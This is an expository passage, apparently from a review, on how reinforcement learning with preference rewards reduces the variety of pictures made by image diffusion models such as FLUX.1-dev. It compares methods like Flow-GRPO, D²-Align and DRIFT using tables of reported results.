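The variety of a model's pictures can fall even when the entropy of its last step stays the same. In a simple example, each picture is a single number equal to a · z plus noise, where z is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the noise, added in the last step, has standard deviation 0.5. If training reduces a from 3 to 0, the standard deviation of the pictures falls from about 3.04 to 0.5. The last step's entropy doesn't change because its noise is the same.

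Text behaves differently because the reader sees every step. A text is its sequence of tokens, so the average entropies of the tokens add up to the entropy of the whole text. In an image model, the entropies of the steps add up to the entropy of the whole path from noise to image, but the user sees only the final image. The path's entropy can therefore stay constant while more and more paths lead to similar images.

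Tan and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the policy gradient, which they rewrite using two reverse KL divergences. The first pulls the policy towards a version of the old policy that favors high rewards. They describe the second as holding the policy near the old one, but it has the opposite sign, so it cancels the restraint in the first and leaves only the objective of increasing the average reward. Without a penalty, that objective is enough to explain the concentration on high-scoring pictures, whatever the direction of the divergence.

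Their alternative, perceptual entropy, measures how much the noise in each step changes what an image-recognition network detects in the picture. They add this amount to the reward as a bonus. In a variant, they subtract the usual entropy term from the bonus. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, a large open image model, trained on PickScore. They measure variety among images made from the same prompt, using features from DINO, a network that played no part in training these models.

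| | PickScore | Average distance | Effective number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With usual entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| With perceptual entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| With variant of the bonus | 0.246 | 0.61 | 3.61 |

The usual entropy bonus preserved no variety, as the formula predicts. The KL penalty preserved more, but the run that used it also gained less reward. Its PickScore rose 41% as much as Flow-GRPO's, and its effective number of pictures fell 65% as much. Stopping Flow-GRPO earlier might have worked as well.

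The perceptual entropy bonus gave a better trade-off, but doubling its weight raised the effective number of pictures to 6.41, well above the base model's. Barceló and colleagues warn that such a score may come from pictures outside the base model's normal range.

### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025; accepted at CVPR 2026) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for convergence on a narrow range of pictures that a preference model scores highly. To measure it, the paper introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts, and tones such as "black and white".

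The benchmark's prompts explicitly request different things, so it tests whether a model can still produce the range of pictures users ask for. Tan and colleagues instead compared many pictures made from one prompt. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. D²-Align is their own method, DanceGRPO is another adaptation of GRPO to image models, and SRPO is an earlier method that follows the reward's gradient. Lower is better for face similarity, and higher is better for everything else.

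| | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest reward and the worst result on all four measures of variety. Its coverage of artistic styles fell by three quarters.

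Chen and colleagues propose that the bias of the reward model drives the collapse. HPSv2.1 tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. It scores a picture by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's embedding, and the team noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture to a level closer to human judgment. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned shift b. It adds b to the prompt's embedding e to get e₊, subtracts it to get e₋, and rescales both to a fixed length. The corrected reward then compares the picture with

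e₋ + 1.5 · ( e₊ − e₋ )

The method learns b while the image model is frozen, then freezes b and trains the image model on the corrected reward.

The correction clearly helps, but its success is weaker evidence about what causes the collapse. The method chooses b to raise the scores of the base model's pictures, without using human judgments of bias. The shift may therefore work partly by raising the reward for the base model's usual look, which would restrain the model much as a penalty does. D²-Align also follows the gradient of the reward, unlike the two GRPO methods, so the table compares different optimizers as well as different rewards. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence by showing that training on the uncorrected reward gave worse results and that adding the learned shift to other methods reduced their collapse too.

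Adding the CLIP score to the reward also raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133. Its HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.367 to 0.343, so part of the improvement may come from weaker optimization of the preference reward.

### The reward or the objective

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* attributes more of the problem to reinforcement learning itself. Its title refers to a distribution with all its probability at one point. If a single picture has the highest reward, the target approaches such a distribution as β falls to zero, even with a perfect reward model. The paper also faults the optimizer, because the KL penalty gives it no signal to bring back a kind of picture it no longer samples.

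The argument about the target assumes that two pictures rarely get exactly the same score, which holds for preference models but not for a pass-or-fail composition reward. Many pictures share the maximum pass-or-fail score, so the limit is the base model restricted to correct pictures. The experiments used only preference rewards, so they couldn't show this difference.

DRIFT changes training in three ways. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which removes extreme rewards. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group. This bonus changes what the objective favors, because by the paper's own calculation the total bonus depends on how different the finished picture is from the others, although the paper presents a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.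 DRIFT's success shows that training can reach the same reward while losing less variety, but it can't show how much of the loss came from the objective and how much from the optimizer.

The two explanations are compatible, and they suit different measurements. If a user asks for a black-and-white photograph and gets a glossy color picture, a high score from the reward model is an error. Bias in the reward model is therefore a natural explanation for much of what DivGenBench measures. If a user asks for a portrait 100 times and gets nearly the same excellent portrait each time, the reward model's score for every picture may be correct. The objective scores pictures one at a time, so it does not reward differences between them.

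### Predictions for preference rewards

The formula for the target distribution predicts that a graded reward will cause collapse even with a typical KL penalty. Tan and colleagues' penalized run used β = 0.001. If two images are equally likely under the base model and have PickScores of 0.226 and 0.243, the averages before and after training with Flow-GRPO, then with these raw scores the target distribution makes the higher-scoring image about 24 million times as probable as the other. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within the group, which strengthens the preference further when scores are this close. The variety that remained in the penalized run probably reflects how far training had gone more than the target distribution itself, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that the penalty mainly delays the damage.

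Early loss of variety also limited the reward, as it had in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Tan and colleagues' variant reached a higher PickScore than Flow-GRPO while keeping more variety, so the pictures Flow-GRPO collapsed onto were not the highest-scoring ones available.

Training on a preference reward, like training on file size, can damage abilities that contribute little or nothing to the reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO reduced composition accuracy from 0.66 to 0.52, apparently because the preference model gave too little weight to whether the right objects were present.

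The rule-based rewards were a poor guide to how the damage from a preference reward would look. Under PickScore, quality scores rose and the damage was visible only across several pictures side by side, whereas the composition runs had suggested crude pictures and falling scores. The penalty's success with composition also did not carry over to PickScore, because it depended on many pictures sharing the same reward.

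The *Flow-GRPO* scores for PickScore did not show the later decline in Gao and colleagues' over-optimization curves either. All the outside measures were still above the base model's level at the end of training, but three of them are preference models, including PickScore itself, and may share its blind spots. Human ratings throughout a longer run would show whether the decline was absent or these models failed to detect it.
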